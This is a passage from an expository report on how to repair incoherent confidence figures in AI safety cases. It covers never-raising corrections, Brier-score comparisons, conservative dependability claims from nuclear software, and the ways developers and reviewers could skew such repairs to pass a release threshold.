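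Many such corrections exist, because C stays at 0.70 as long as the limits for A and B add up to 1.70. The developer could lower only A, only B, or both. The developer could also avoid choosing by taking the lowest limit for each claim across a set of coherent corrections. The resulting limits, here 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 for A, B and C, are also coherent by a theorem that Quaeghebeur uses.

Refusing to raise any claim has a cost in accuracy. The table compares total Brier penalties:

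| True claims | Stated | Ordinary repair | Never-raising repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.103 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| A and C | 0.903 | 0.795 | 0.786 |
| A only | 1.303 | 1.295 | 1.186 |
| B only | 1.403 | 1.395 | 1.286 |
| A and B (the step fails) | 0.503 | 0.595 | 0.536 |

If all three claims are true, the total rises from 0.1025 to 0.136, so the never-raising repair is not guaranteed to improve accuracy. In the other six worlds that the implication allows, it is more accurate than both the stated numbers and the ordinary repair. It therefore reduces accuracy only when the system is safe for the reasons the developer gave, and many safety reviewers would accept that.

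If the step itself fails, the stated numbers score best, but the never-raising repair still does better than the ordinary one.

If the implication holds, the never-raising repair gives a lower expected total error than the stated numbers whenever the chance that all three claims are true is below 77.5%. Someone who believes the 0.70 for C must put that chance at no more than 70% and should expect an improvement, while someone who believes the 0.95 and 0.90 must put it at 85% or more and should expect a loss. The rule makes most sense for a team that trusts the direct judgement of C more than the subclaims, or that cares much more about not overstating C than about total accuracy.

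The rule is cautious only if the claims are worded so that each one supports safety when true. If the form includes "an attacker will get past the safeguards" with a probability of 0.10, not raising that number could understate a danger. Some lists also can't be repaired without raising a number. If an assessor gives a claim 0.30 and its negation 0.60, at least one of the two has to rise.

A simpler rule gives the same answer for the release decision. Because that decision needs only one number, the developer can leave the list unchanged, though incoherent, and use the lower of the direct judgement, 0.70, and the figure calculated from the subclaims, 0.85.

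### Conservative claims about dependability

Engineers faced a similar problem with the software that helps to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so a review of the wider safety case led to a weaker requirement of 1 in 1,000. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that a claim ten times weaker must be safe to treat as true, and they work out when such reasoning is valid.

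Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure on demand is below y. The worst case compatible with this belief is that the probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The result can never be smaller than the expert's doubt, x. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, the expert needs 99.91% confidence that the true figure is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues admit that this requirement is too demanding to be useful without further evidence.

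The formula shows how a repair would change a risk estimate. Suppose C is the claim that a deployment has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident. With the stated confidence of 0.70, the cautious estimate of that chance is about 0.301. Projection reduces it to 0.251, and calculating the confidence in C from the subclaims reduces it to 0.151. Nearly all of each estimate comes from doubt about C, so a repair that removes five percentage points of doubt lowers the estimated risk by about five percentage points, even though nobody has learned anything new about the system.

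Evidence from operation works much better. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The safe figure is 0.0105 before any testing and falls to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure.

The figure stays above 0.0005 however long the successful run, unless the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is 50%, the figure after 1,000 successful demands is 0.00019. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain the certification of commercial aircraft in a similar way. Testing alone would take well over a century even with 1,000 copies of a system running continuously, so testing has to build on prior confidence that the system contains few or no critical faults.

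These results assume that the tests represent real use and that testers recognise every failure. The first assumption is less likely to hold for cyber misuse, because attackers search for failures that the tests missed.

Bishop and colleagues also warn that beliefs chosen to be pessimistic about one quantity may not be pessimistic about another. In the example with 50 successful demands, the beliefs that are worst for the next demand give a 60.4% chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands, while other beliefs that fit the expert's statement give only about 60.2%. The gap is small here, but a developer who needs a cautious figure for a whole deployment should calculate it using the beliefs that are worst for that deployment.

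### When the developer chooses the settings

A developer who wants to release a system has a reason to prefer a repair that raises the probability of the top claim. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the ordinary repair gives C a probability of 0.75. Two changes, neither of which looks drastic on its own, would bring C up to the threshold. If the form lists A and B twice each, under different headings, C rises to 0.775. If the developer also halves C's weight because the reviewer's judgement was "high-level", C reaches 0.80.

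The developer can also influence the result through the subclaims. If its specialists rate both A and B at 0.99 instead of 0.95 and 0.90, projection raises the reviewer's 0.70 to 0.793, even if the reviewer's worry had nothing to do with A or B.

A reviewer who understands the method can adjust the numbers they enter to get the repaired value they want. With A at 0.95 and B at 0.90, a reviewer who wants C to be 0.70 after the repair has to enter 0.625. Once reviewers do this, the form no longer records what they believe, and the accuracy guarantee compares the repair with numbers that nobody believes.

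Outside standards could limit these choices, but few exist. Barrett and colleagues know of no standard guidelines for how frontier AI developers should assess confidence. They also note that AI has no equivalent of the standards for car electronics and aircraft software, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. It would make sense to give the external challengers control of the claim list, the distance and the weights, and to apply the release threshold to the reviewer's original number. A repaired figure could then inform the discussion without determining the release decision.

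### Whether any safety case has used projection

Searches of the research literature found no safety case that used projection to repair its confidence figures. The searches were not exhaustive, and companies may have used projection in safety cases they haven't published.

The methods that do appear work differently. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the twelve that Graydon and Holloway reviewed into six based on Dempster–Shafer theory or other evidential reasoning, five based on Bayesian networks and one based on weighted averages. Barrett and colleagues used the product rule and the sum of doubts, and Nešić and colleagues calculate their lower limit with a Bayesian network. When a method calculates the figure for the top claim from the claims below it, there is no direct judgement to reconcile with the result. A developer who based a release on a repaired top claim would have to defend each setting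 without a published precedent to cite.
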